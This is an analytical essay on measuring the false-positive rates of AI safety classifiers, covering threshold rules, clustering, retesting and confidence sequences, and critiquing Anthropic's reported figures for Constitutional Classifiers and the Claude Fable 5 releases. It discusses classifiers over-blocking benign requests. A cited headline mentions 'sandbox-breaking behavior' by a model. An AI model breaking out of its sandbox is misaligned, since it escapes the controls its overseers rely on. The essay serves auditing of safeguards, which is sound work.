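Neyman–Pearson classification aims to catch as much harmful content as possible while keeping the FPR under a fixed limit. Tong and colleagues' version works with any classifier that produces scores, and sets the threshold using the sorted scores (order statistics) of benign examples. The developer follows four steps.

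1. Split the benign examples at random into two halves, and train the classifier on the first half together with the harmful examples.
2. Score the *n* benign examples in the second half and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
3. For each rank *k*, calculate the highest possible chance that a threshold at the *k*-th score has a true FPR above the limit.
4. Choose the lowest rank for which this chance is at most 5%, and flag anything that scores higher than the example at that rank.

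In the simplest case, the threshold is the highest of *n* benign scores. Let *c* be the score that exactly 0.1% of benign traffic exceeds, so that a threshold below *c* gives an FPR above 0.1%. The highest score is below *c* only if all *n* scores are, which happens with probability 0.999^*n*. This probability falls to 5% at *n* = 2,995. With fewer scores, using even the highest one as the threshold doesn't ensure an FPR of at most 0.1% with 95% confidence.

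For lower ranks, the calculation has to allow for some benign scores above the threshold. If the limit is α, the chance in step 3 is

*v*(*k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × (1 − α)^*j* × α^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*,

where C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* items from *n*. This is the probability that a classifier with an FPR of exactly α would flag at most *n* − *k* of *n* benign examples. The exact upper bound uses the same sum, so the sample sizes match those given earlier. About 4,740 benign scores allow the second-highest as the threshold, and about 6,290 allow the third-highest. With 10,000 scores, four may lie above the threshold, compared with ten under the usual method.

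The minimum of 2,995 applies only to the second half of the benign examples. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out that controlling the FPR this way requires no minimum amount of training data, although Tong and colleagues note that more training data reduces missed harm. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) still use the rule in *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification*, with a default limit of 10% and a 10% chance of exceeding it, which is far too loose for a safety classifier's FPR.

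Tied scores make the rule stricter than necessary. If a language model grades exchanges with whole numbers from 0 to 10, thousands of exchanges may share the top grade. The developer then has to flag all of them or none, so there may be no threshold that gives an FPR near 0.1%.

### What the highest score costs in missed harm

A threshold set at the highest of 2,995 benign scores depends on a single example that happened to be in the sample. The resulting FPR averages 0.033%, a third of the limit, and the system misses harmful exchanges that a lower threshold would have caught. How many it misses depends on how the scores are distributed.

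In this invented example, benign scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and harmful scores with mean 5, both with standard deviation 1. The limit on the false-positive rate is 0.1% at 95% confidence.

| Benign scores | Allowed above the threshold | Typical true FPR | Harm missed, typically | Harm missed, unluckiest one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,995 | 0 | 0.023% | 6.7% | 20% or more |
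| 10,000 | 4 | 0.047% | 4.5% | 7.3% or more |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.084% | 3.2% | 3.6% or more |
| Unlimited | – | 0.1% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

With the smallest sample, the system typically misses more than twice as much harm as it must to stay within the limit. A developer with plenty of benign traffic therefore has a safety reason to collect far more than 2,995 scores.

Mislabelled examples can do even more damage. If a developer treats 2,995 unlabelled exchanges as benign and 0.01% of traffic is harmful, the sample has a 26% chance of containing at least one harmful exchange. A good classifier will give that exchange a very high score, which then becomes the threshold. Experts can prevent this by reading the highest-scoring exchanges and removing the harmful ones. They don't need to read the rest, because the labels on lower-scoring exchanges hardly affect the threshold.

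In principle, the order-statistic rule gives a valid guarantee without a final set. The guarantee assumes that the developer fixed the scoring method beforehand, that the examples are a random sample of the traffic the claim covers, and that the deployed system behaves like the tested one. The developer can't detect a failure of these assumptions from the tuning examples, so a public claim should still be based on a final set.

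That final set has to be larger than the tuning set, or the developer has to choose a stricter threshold than the rule requires. Suppose the developer sets the threshold so that four of 10,000 benign tuning examples score above it, then tests on another 10,000 and allows four false alarms. The two samples are interchangeable, so the system passes only half the time. With 19,440 examples in the final set and 12 false alarms allowed, it passes about 74% of the time.

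### A calibration test on card transactions

Berlin's July 2026 study of a fraud detector at Cisco is a good example of separating the data. The data set contains 284,807 European card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. Berlin trained a simple detector on 30% of the transactions and used 59,706 benign ones from the remainder to map scores to FPRs. Berlin kept another 139,315 benign transactions out of both steps.

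The method converts raw scores to a scale on which each score corresponds to a fixed FPR, such as 0.1% at a score of 0.5 and 0.01% at 0.7. After retraining the detector, a developer repeats the conversion so that users of the scores can keep the same thresholds. The study compared the FPR with its target at four points on the scale.

| Target FPR | FPR on the fitting data | FPR on the held-out data |
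|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.999% | 10.053% |
| 1% | 0.9999% | 1.023% |
| 0.1% | 0.1005% | 0.1005% |
| 0.01% | 0.0100% | 0.0093% |

The rates on the fitting data match the targets because Berlin used that data to set the thresholds. Only the held-out column is evidence that the method works. Its last entry is the 13-flag result discussed earlier, with an exact interval of 0.0050% to 0.0160%.

The close match at 0.01% was partly luck. About six fitting transactions scored above that threshold, too few to set it precisely. If Berlin repeated the fitting with new transactions, the true FPR would fall between about 0.004% and 0.018% nine times out of ten. Unlike the order-statistic rule, the method is designed to match the target FPR rather than stay below it. To guarantee an FPR of at most 0.01% with 95% confidence, the order-statistic rule would have allowed only one of the 59,706 transactions above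 the threshold.

Card transactions are also much simpler than conversations. Each is a row of numbers, and whether it was fraudulent doesn't depend on how experts interpret a policy. The split was random, so the held-out transactions came from the same population as those used for fitting. The study supports the calibration procedure but does not show that a safety classifier's threshold will give the same false-positive rate on next month's traffic.

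### WildChat and OR-Bench as tuning sets

*Constitutional Classifiers* set two thresholds, one for the input classifier and one for the output classifier. Anthropic tried different combinations and kept the one that caught the most attacks in a test collection while meeting three limits. Two were the WildChat limits described earlier (0.5 percentage points and 5%). The third was that the system's refusal rate on OR-Bench prompts could be at most 5 percentage points higher than the unguarded model's.

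Such a search tends to pick combinations that happened to produce few false alarms on those prompts, so the rates measured on WildChat and OR-Bench can't also serve as the final estimates. Anthropic avoided this problem by measuring its 0.38% increase in refusals on separate Claude.ai conversations. The order-statistic rule doesn't cover a search that varies two thresholds independently. A developer could still apply it by deciding beforehand how one threshold will change with the other, which leaves only one number to choose.

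The chosen thresholds gave very different rates on different material. On 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the model refused. They flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU but 26% of those in the harder GPQA.

Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler target of 0.1% refusals on WildChat. Two systems set this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of production traffic, and a cascade with this setting on its second stage refused 0.036%. The final system's 0.05% can't be compared this way because they report no WildChat rate for it.

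In all three cases, WildChat gave a higher rate than production. This is useful evidence that WildChat was a cautious tuning set for Anthropic's weapons classifiers on Anthropic's traffic at the time, but weak evidence about other classifiers or traffic, since the three systems came from one company and had similar training. A programming tool or a service for biologists could easily have a higher rate in production than on WildChat.

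The comparison also can't show why the production rates were lower. Both figures are flag rates, so WildChat may contain more harmful conversations or more benign ones that resemble them. Chance in setting the threshold could also explain some of the gap. If Cunningham and colleagues had used 10,000 WildChat conversations, 0.1% would be ten flags, and the true WildChat rate could plausibly be from 0.05% to 0.17%. With 100,000 conversations, this error would be much smaller.

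Two classifiers with the same false-positive rate on WildChat can have different rates elsewhere, so a comparison "at the same FPR" holds only for the prompts used to set the thresholds. The first two systems had identical settings, but one refused almost twice as much production traffic as the other. They guarded different models, so some of the difference may come from their users. Cunningham and colleagues also compared a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activations, with separate classifier models. All were set to 0.1%, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests.

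Statisticians have methods for moving a threshold from one population to another. *Shift-adjusted Neyman–Pearson classifiers via single index modeling (SACSIM)*, for example, addresses the problem for clinical decisions. Any such adjustment requires either information about the new population or assumptions about how it differs from the old one. A developer who can run a shadow deployment can set the threshold more directly, by choosing it on production traffic and testing it on later traffic. Public conversations are then most useful for choosing a provisional threshold before production data exist.

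### Thresholds beyond the observed scores

A sample of benign examples directly shows only that the FPR is probably low at thresholds above the sample's highest score. A single transaction in Berlin's fitting data represents an FPR of 0.0017%, but the converted scale continues to 0.001% and 0.0001% by extending a straight line through the two lowest observed points. Berlin states that the extended points are "not new statistical evidence".

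Extending the line assumes that benign scores keep getting rarer at the same rate beyond the data. This assumption can fail. Suppose that in a sample of 3,000 benign exchanges, 1% score above 4.6 and 0.1% above 6.9, so the FPR falls tenfold each time the threshold rises by 2.3 points. A developer who wants an FPR of 0.001% continues the pattern and sets the threshold at 11.5.

But suppose also that 0.02% of benign traffic consists of toxicology coursework, which the classifier always scores above 12. The sample has a 55% chance of containing none of it, in which case the curve looks smooth. At a threshold of 11.5, the true FPR is about 0.021%, or 21 times the target. Safety classifiers are prone to this failure because false alarms often come from small groups of users with unusual but legitimate questions.

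A more elaborate curve would not solve the problem. Berlin considers a sample of 50,000 benign examples, of which about 50 exceed the threshold for an FPR of 0.1%. A refined formula for assigning rates to the sorted scores changes the result by about 0.6%, but sampling error is about 28%. The sample has no examples above its highest score, so it cannot be used to check any formula there.

An extrapolated threshold can still be a reasonable first guess, as long as the developer tests it on a final set large enough to support the claimed false-positive rate. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.001% requires about 300,000 benign examples with no false alarms.

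## Correlated data, repeated tests and changing classifiers

The sample sizes given so far assume that benign examples are independent, the evaluator tests only once, and the classifier stays the same. In practice, users send many similar requests, developers retest classifiers that fail, and Anthropic changed the classifiers on its Fable models at least four times between June and November 2026.

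### Exchanges from the same user

False alarms cluster within users as well as within sessions, so ten exchanges from one user carry less information than ten from different users. Test prompts built from one template have the same problem, because a classifier triggered by the template's wording may flag them all.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is zero if a user's exchanges are independent and one if they all have the same outcome. When false alarms are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a randomly picked exchange is a false alarm, given that another exchange from the same user is one.

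To see how ρ affects a test, score each exchange as one if it is a false alarm and zero otherwise. Each score has variance *p*(1 − *p*), and two scores from the same user have covariance ρ*p*(1 − *p*). The total for a user with *m* exchanges includes *m* variances and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances, so its variance is

*m* × *p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

Independent exchanges would give only *m* × *p*(1 − *p*). The extra factor,

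design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ,

shows how much clustering inflates the variance. Dividing the number of exchanges by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

Suppose an evaluator tests 5,000 benign exchanges, ten from each of 500 users, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, and the effective sample size is about 1,790. If the classifier flags nothing, the upper bound on the FPR is 0.17%, instead of the 0.06% it would be if the exchanges were independent.

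That is about as high as the bound can get with ρ = 0.2. It can be lower because the chance of a clean run also depends on how the false alarms are spread across users. If a few users each got false alarms on 20% of their exchanges and nobody else got any, ρ would still be about 0.2 but the bound would be 0.13%.

A clean sample contains no information about ρ, so the evaluator has to take it from earlier data or assume the worst case, ρ = 1. In that case, the 500 users count as only 500 examples and the bound is 0.60%. Jordan's finding that models usually repeat a refusal suggests ρ could be high when users ask nearly the same question several times.

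Uneven use reduces the effective sample size further. Suppose 50 heavy users send 55 exchanges each and the other 450 users send five each. The average is still ten per user, but *m* should be averaged over exchanges rather than users, because most exchanges come from heavy users. This gives *m* = 32.5, a design effect of 7.3, an effective sample size of about 685 and an upper bound of 0.44%.

The simplest remedy is to sample one exchange per user. An evaluator then needs 2,995 users with no false alarms to support a limit of 0.1%. This method gives every user equal weight, so it estimates the average rate per user. To estimate the rate per exchange, a developer with a large log can draw exchanges at random from the whole log. If a million users sent ten exchanges each, a random sample of 5,000 exchanges would contain only about 11 pairs from the same user. Clustering matters much more when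 the traffic comes from a few early customers or when the evaluator samples whole sessions.

If the evaluator has already collected several exchanges per user, they can resample whole users. With 500 users, they draw 500 at random, allowing repeats, keep all of each drawn user's exchanges, and calculate the FPR. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the spread of the results gives a confidence interval that accounts for clustering by user.

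Suppose the 5,000 exchanges include 20 false alarms, an observed rate of 0.4%. If the exchanges were independent, the 95% interval would run from 0.24% to 0.62%. But if four users had five false alarms each, resampling users gives an interval of about 0.1% to 0.8%. This is still slightly too narrow, because resampling is unreliable with so few affected users. An exact interval for the share of affected users, converted to a rate per exchange, runs from 0.11% to 1.02%. If no users are affected, every resample gives a rate of zero, so the evaluator has to use the exact bound on the share of affected users.

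Clustering also affects estimates from flagged traffic. The smaller developer in the earlier example had 43 false alarms in 100,000 exchanges, which gave a range of 0.031% to 0.058%. If those false alarms came from only ten users, the range would be roughly 0.02% to 0.08%.

In test sets built from templates, prompts are clustered by template instead of by user. With ρ = 0.2, 5,000 prompts from 50 templates carry about as much information as 240 independent prompts.

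### Retesting until the classifier passes

A classifier whose true FPR is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing a 95% test. If the developer retests it on new examples until it passes, the chance that it passes within five attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. Within 20 attempts, the chance is 64%.

Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the developer runs five tests of 2,995 examples each, which produce 3, 2, 4, 2 and 0 false alarms. The last test alone would support the claim that the false-positive rate is below the limit. But the five tests together produced 11 false alarms in 14,975 examples, which gives an upper bound of 0.12%, so the claim fails. Pooling every attempt is right when the classifier hasn't changed.

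A developer who retrains the classifier after each failure can't pool the results, because they describe different classifiers. If every version's false-positive rate is exactly at the limit, the chance that at least one of five passes is still 23%. The developer can reduce this chance by using a stricter confidence level. With five planned attempts at 99% confidence, each attempt needs 4,603 clean examples, and that chance stays just under 5%.

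If the number of attempts isn't known in advance, the developer can allow a 2.5% risk on the first attempt and halve it on each later one, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs about 3,690 clean examples, and each later one needs about 690 more than the one before. Either way, the developer should publish the number of attempts, because a reader who sees only the successful one can't correct for the others.

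Extending a single test has a similar effect. Suppose an evaluator passes a classifier if it raises no false alarms in 2,995 examples and, each time it fails, extends the test to allow up to one in 4,740, then two in 6,290, then three in 7,750. Each test is valid alone, but a classifier exactly at the limit passes at one of the four points about 11% of the time, and with unlimited extensions it would eventually pass.

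### Bounds that stay valid during monitoring

After release, a developer will want to check the FPR every day. A confidence sequence allows this by giving a new bound after every exchange, with at least a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct. Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced the idea in 1967.

One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the FPR is below 0.1%. Each benign exchange that passes multiplies the gambler's money by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005. Each false alarm halves it. If the true FPR is 0.1%, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is

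0.999 × (0.9995/0.999) + 0.001 × 0.5 = 1.

If the true FPR is above 0.1%, the gambler loses money on average. In a fair or losing game, the chance of turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20, however long the game lasts. The developer can therefore check the balance after every exchange and claim an FPR below 0.1% at 95% confidence as soon as it reaches $20.

With no false alarms, the betting test takes 5,987 exchanges, twice as many as the fixed test. Each false alarm adds about 1,385. If the true FPR is 0.05%, the betting test takes about 19,500 exchanges on average, close to the 19,440 in the fixed test that allows 12 false alarms. A classifier with that FPR passes the fixed test 82% of the time. It is certain to pass the betting test eventually, though an unlucky run could take far longer than the average.

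The developer can also run a separate bet against every possible limit, each time betting that the true rate is half that limit. The lowest limit whose gambler has reached $20 is then the upper bound. After *n* exchanges and *x* false alarms, it is approximately

(6 + 1.4*x*) / *n*.

The table compares it with the ordinary exact bound for an invented period of monitoring.

| Benign exchanges so far | False alarms so far | Ordinary 95% bound | Confidence sequence |
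|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2 | 0.126% | 0.175% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.092% | 0.115% |
| 20,000 | 9 | 0.079% | 0.092% |
| 40,000 | 20 | 0.073% | 0.084% |

The ordinary bound falls below 0.1% at 10,000 exchanges, but it is valid only if the developer had planned to check the results only at that point. The confidence sequence needs somewhat more data to support the claim. The bound from this simple formula also stays at least about 39% above the observed rate, however long the run. Versions that spread the gambler's money over several bets don't have this limitation.

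The developer can bet in the other direction to get a warning that the FPR has risen above the limit. If each false alarm doubles the money and each pass reduces it by about 0.1%, five false alarms in quick succession are enough to reach $20. Five from the same user would also reach $20, so the developer should again count only one exchange per user. When the developer changes the classifier, the betting has to start again from $1.

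### How precisely a reduction is known

Developers often announce a percentage reduction in false alarms instead of a false-positive rate. The uncertainty in that percentage depends on the number of false alarms before and after the change, and hardly at all on the amount of traffic.

Suppose an old version raises *a* false alarms and a new one raises *b* on an equal amount of different traffic. The ratio *b*/*a* is easiest to handle on a logarithmic scale, where its 95% interval is approximately

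ln(*b*/*a*) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*).

If a count falls from 100 to 15, the ratio is 0.15 and the standard error of its logarithm is 0.277. The 95% interval for the ratio is 0.087 to 0.258, so the estimated reduction is 85%, with an interval of about 74% to 91%.

| False alarms, old version | False alarms, new version | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 85% | 50% to 96% |
| 100 | 15 | 85% | 74% to 91% |
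| 2,000 | 300 | 85% | 83% to 87% |
| 100 | 40 | 60% | 42% to 72% |

An "85% reduction" could describe any of the first three rows, so the developer should publish the counts. Clustering also widens the range. If the 100 false alarms came from 20 users and the 15 from three, the range would be about 50% to 96%, as in the first row.

A percentage reduction also doesn't show how low the rate is. An 85% reduction could mean that the FPR fell from 10% to 1.5% or from 0.1% to 0.015%.

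### Running both versions on the same items

A paired test runs both versions of the classifier on the same benign items. Only the items on which they disagree affect the difference between their false-positive rates. If the versions are equally good, each disagreement is as likely to favor one as the other, so five disagreements would all favor the new version one time in 32. Quinn McNemar published the standard version of this test in 1947.

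A paired test runs both versions on the same items. If the new version flags half of the old version's false alarms and nothing else, the test can distinguish an FPR of 0.1% from 0.05% with about 13,400 shared items, instead of 37,000 for each version. If the new version also raises false alarms of its own, for example on 0.02% of items, the number rises to about 20,000. Pairing also saves expert time, because experts need to read only the items that at least one version flagged.

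Pairing helps much less when the reduction is large. Suppose false alarms fall from 100 to 15. Both versions flag the same 13 items, the old version alone flags another 87, and the new version alone flags another two. Pairing narrows the range for the estimated reduction only from 74%–91% to 76%–91%, because the small number of remaining false alarms still causes most of the uncertainty.

The items must be a random sample of benign traffic. A collection of known false alarms, such as exchanges that users complained about, can exaggerate the new version's improvement because it includes only exchanges that the old version wrongly flagged. If the new version flags 15 of 100 old false alarms, the reduction looks like 85%. If it also flags 30 benign exchanges that the old version passed, it produces 45 false alarms in total, and the true reduction is 55%.

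### Claude Fable 5 from June to November 2026

Measurements can go out of date quickly, as Fable 5 shows. At the June 9 launch, Anthropic gave one combined figure for all its safeguards (under 5% of sessions), so later reductions in biology or cybersecurity have no published starting rate.

Anthropic also limited the model's help with developing frontier language models, without telling the user or switching to another model. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it removed the limit within 48 hours. An outside tester who counted fallbacks would have missed these cases.

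Anthropic suspended the model on June 12 because of US export controls. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports tests of that first version. Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, saw fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, and the evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35%. The same source calls any score taken with the classifiers running "a moving target".

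The classifier changed on July 1, when Fable 5 returned with a new one for cybersecurity. Anthropic said the new classifier blocked the bypass technique it was trained to stop in over 99% of cases. On false positives, Anthropic said only that the classifier would flag benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. A classifier that flagged everything would block the technique every time, so the 99% is hard to interpret without a figure for the increase in false alarms. *'Access versus catastrophe'* (Constantin, 2026) mentions user reports from these months of benign requests being flagged and sessions stopping mid-task.

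For its August 7 biology update, Anthropic reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks across its products "in our testing". The main text doesn't include the counts, the test period or an uncertainty interval. Anthropic also says it verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but gives no figure.

The 85% fall in fallbacks counts correct flags as well as false alarms. Suppose that ten of every 100 fallbacks before the update were correct and that the new classifier still flags those ten. If the total falls from 100 to 15, false alarms fall from 90 to five, or by 94%. If the new classifier missed some of the ten, the fall in false alarms would be smaller. The 85% could therefore understate the improvement for benign users, but we can't calculate by how much without knowing how many of the flags were correct.

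Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports 60% fewer false positives from the cybersecurity safeguards, while Axios reports roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users. These are different measures, but both figures could be right if nearly all interventions were false positives, or if correct flags fell by a similar share.

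The effect of a 60% fall also depends on the baseline, because the July classifier had raised the number of false alarms. If there were 100 at launch and 150 in July, on equal traffic, a 60% fall would leave 60 false alarms if measured from July but 40 if measured from launch. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 compares the new safeguards with Fable 5's "at launch", but says only that the new ones cause fewer false positives. It adds that the new safeguards are still more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

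The system card also describes a wider safety margin, which Anthropic chose because the model has stronger cybersecurity skills. The new permission to search source code for vulnerabilities would reduce flags and the wider margin would increase them, so the 60% reflects both changes and any gain in accuracy.

The meaning of "false positive" also seems to have shifted. In August, Anthropic used the term for benign requests inside the safety margin. The system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", which could exclude the deliberate blocks in the margin. As a hypothetical example, an old classifier might block 50 benign requests by mistake and 50 in the margin, while a new one blocks 20 by mistake and 70 in the margin. False positives would fall by 60% under the narrower definition, but blocked benign requests would fall by only 10%. The reported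 drop in interventions per session suggests that the real improvement was much larger than 10%.

The September figures for biology most likely repeat the August reduction. Axios reports 85% fewer interventions on medical or biology questions, the same percentage as in August, and the system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Counting the reduction twice would imply that only 2% of the original fallbacks remained, instead of 15%.

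*The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) discusses a comparison from the Fable 5.1 launch between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which is the same model with more permissive safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which its "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. The task areas include physics simulation and formal proofs but not cybersecurity, so these interventions were probably false positives.

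paddo considers the gap real because each score has a standard error of about two points. But the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 2.8 points, and the interval for a gap of 5.1 points would run from about −0.4 to 10.6. Both versions attempted the same tasks, so a paired analysis might well give a narrower interval. It would need the result for each task. Anthropic's wording also implies that it had already replaced the classifier behind the Fable score by the time it published the table.

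Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1 in early testing on the Claude.ai website, Claude Code and Cowork. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before.

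These figures are easier to interpret than the September ones because they have a clear baseline and the products tested are named. If cybersecurity and biology account for all blocks, the overall fall of 55% implies that about three quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Out of every 100 blocks, cybersecurity blocks would have fallen from about 75 to 30, and biology blocks from about 25 to 15.

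But blocks include correct flags, and Help Net Security reports no counts. Anthropic had also recently expanded the programs that give approved organisations access to Mythos. If the tests compared live traffic, some of the fall could have come from security teams and biologists moving their most frequently flagged requests to Mythos.

| Date (2026) | Change | Published figure | What the figure counts |
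|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Launch of Fable 5 | Under 5% | Sessions with any safeguard triggered |
| July 1 | New cybersecurity classifier | None for false positives | – |
| August 7 | New biology rules and classifier | About 85% fewer | Biology fallbacks, correct or not |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with updated cybersecurity safeguards | About 60% fewer | False positives, or interventions per session |
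| November 9 | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer (cybersecurity), 40% fewer (biology) | Blocks, correct or not |

Multiplying the reductions is risky, especially for cybersecurity. Two falls of 60% would leave 16% of the original cybersecurity blocks, and falls of 85% and 40% would leave 9% of the biology blocks. The biology calculation is safer because fallbacks and blocks are nearly the same thing and the September safeguards were apparently unchanged. The cybersecurity calculation combines different units, an uncertain baseline and a change of policy. Anthropic could avoid these problems by running every new classifier on the same random sample of benign exchanges, never used for training, and publishing the number flagged each time.

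## Judging published claims

Readers often quote three of Anthropic's figures as false-positive rates: 0.38% for its first Constitutional Classifiers, 0.05% for their successor, and under 5% for Claude Fable 5. For each figure, an auditor can ask what Anthropic counted, on which traffic, and how many items there were. The auditor can also ask who decided which items were benign, how wide the interval is, and which version of the system the figure applies to.

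| | *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) | *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) | Claude Fable 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published figure | 0.38 percentage points | 0.05% | Under 5% |
| What it counts | Extra conversations refused, compared with the unguarded model | Queries the classifiers would have refused | Sessions with any fallback |
| Traffic | Claude.ai, free and Pro users | Claude Sonnet 4.5, December 2025 | "Early data" |
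| Number of items | 5,000 | Not in the main text | Not in the announcement |
| Labels | None for this sample | None in the main text | None in the announcement |
| Interval | 95% error bars on a chart | Not in the main text | Not in the announcement |
| Subjects covered | Chemical weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Cybersecurity, biology, chemistry, copying of the model |

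None of the three claimed rates is strictly an FPR, because Anthropic counted refusals or fallbacks in all traffic, including harmful traffic. This matters more for some of the claims than for others.

### Nineteen conversations in 5,000

The prototype in *Constitutional Classifiers* refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and nobody needs expert labels to see that almost all of those refusals were wrong. A classifier can't make more correct flags than there are harmful items, so

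FPR ≥ (flag rate − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence).

Even if 1% of the traffic was harmful, the prototype's FPR was at least 43.4%.

Anthropic then added more permitted content to the constitution, reset the thresholds and varied the training data more. On the prototype's subjects (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, or CBRN), the improved method had an FPR of about 1.74% on production traffic, which the paper calls acceptable. The better-known 0.38% comes from a policy that covers only chemical weapons. Comparing it with the prototype's 44% gives a 116-fold improvement, but some of that comes from covering fewer subjects. On the prototype's subjects, the improvement was about 25-fold.

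An increase of 0.38 percentage points in 5,000 conversations is a net 19 more refusals, the number refused with the classifiers minus the number refused without them. Treated as a simple count, 19 in 5,000 has an exact 95% interval of 0.23% to 0.59%. The one-sided upper bound is 0.56%, which is above the 0.5 points that Anthropic had allowed on multi-turn WildChat conversations, so the test couldn't show that the increase stays under that limit. Estimating a rate of 0.38% to within a quarter of its value would take about 17,000 conversations by Berlin's planning rule.

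Expert labels would probably have changed this result very little, and the sample size is a bigger weakness than the lack of them. At a prevalence of 0.01%, a sample of 5,000 would contain at least one harmful conversation about 40% of the time, and rarely more than one.

### "Not statistically significant"

In its summary of the paper, Anthropic adds that the increase "was not statistically significant" in the sample of 5,000, but it doesn't name the test. The error bars on its chart use the normal formula for each system's refusal rate, which suggests that Anthropic compared the two rates as if they came from separate samples.

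If it did, whether the increase is significant depends on how often the unguarded model refuses. Suppose the model alone refused 50 conversations (1%) and the guarded system refused 69. The standard error of the difference is 0.22 points, and the interval for the increase runs from −0.04 to 0.80 points. The same 0.38-point increase would have been significant if the unguarded model had refused fewer than about 0.8% of conversations. Requiring that the two error bars not overlap is a stricter test, which the increase would have failed even at an unguarded rate of 0.3%.

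But Anthropic probably tested every system on the same conversations, since the paper describes one dataset of 5,000. If so, the comparison needs a paired analysis, and the result depends on whether Anthropic also reused the model's answers.

If the classifiers were applied to answers the model had already written, they could only add refusals. The model alone would then have answered all 19 conversations, and the classifiers stopped them. In that case the increase is certainly above zero, and only its size is uncertain. McNemar's test also supports an increase, since 19 disagreements all in the same direction would occur by chance about once in 260,000 tests.

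If the model wrote new answers for each run, some outcomes would change for reasons unrelated to the classifiers. For example, 26 conversations might go from answered to refused and seven from refused to answered. The net increase in refusals would still be 19, and it would be significant because a split this uneven would occur by chance only about 0.1% of the time. The increase would stop being significant only if roughly 95 or more conversations changed outcome.

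| How the two systems were run | Invented result | 95% range for the increase |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversations, same answers | 19 refusals added, none removed | 0.23 to 0.59 points |
| Same conversations, new answers | 26 refusals added, 7 removed | 0.16 to 0.60 points |
| Separate samples of 5,000 | 50 refusals without classifiers, 69 with | −0.04 to 0.80 points |

I would read the published result as a real increase of between 0.2 and 0.6 points. Publishing the four paired counts (refused by both systems, by neither, by only the first, and by only the second) would settle whether that reading is right.

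Even with separate samples, "not significant" would be poor evidence that the classifiers do no harm, because any increase can be insignificant if the test is small enough. The last row of the table is compatible with no increase, but also with one twice the published figure. A developer who wants to claim that a classifier adds few refusals should give an upper bound on the increase.

### One month of shadow traffic

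Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Its flag rate was 0.05%. The FPR on ordinary traffic can't be much higher than the flag rate, so they didn't need expert labels to show that the FPR on those queries was at most about 0.05%.

The lower limit used for the prototype also applies here. If 0.01% of the queries were harmful, at most a fifth of the flags were correct and the FPR was at least 0.04%. If 0.05% or more were harmful, the FPR could have been as low as zero. Expert labels could therefore only have lowered the published figure.

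The main text gives no count of queries and no interval. The range depends on that count:

| Queries, if the flag rate was 0.05% | Flags | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.016% to 0.117% |
| 100,000 | 50 | 0.037% to 0.066% |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 0.046% to 0.055% |

A month of traffic for a widely used model should be well beyond the last row, unless Anthropic scored only a small sample of it. The missing count would be easy to add, and its absence probably doesn't hide a weak result.

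I worry more about which queries are in the denominator. The description of the shadow deployment doesn't specify what other safeguards were acting on the same traffic. Suppose a live classifier blocked 0.07% of queries before the new one could score them, and the new one would have flagged half of those. Without the live classifier, the new one's flag rate would have been about 0.085%, and 0.05% would no longer be an upper limit. An auditor should ask how already-blocked exchanges were counted.

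The 0.05% also leaves out the model's own refusals and any classifiers for other subjects, such as cybersecurity. It is good evidence that the CBRN classifiers alone would have interrupted about one query in 2,000 on that product in that month, but it can't show that 99.95% of harmless requests get an answer.

Anthropic's summary of the work presents the 0.05% as a rate on harmless queries. It also describes the test as "one month of deployment", without the word "shadow", so a reader could easily think the figure comes from live use.

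### An 87% drop

The same summary reports 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The arithmetic is right, but the two figures measure different things. The 0.38% is an increase over an unguarded model, counted per conversation under a chemical-weapons policy, whereas the 0.05% is a total flag rate, counted per query under a policy that covers four kinds of weapon. Counting conversations makes the old figure look worse, while the old policy's narrower scope makes it look better.

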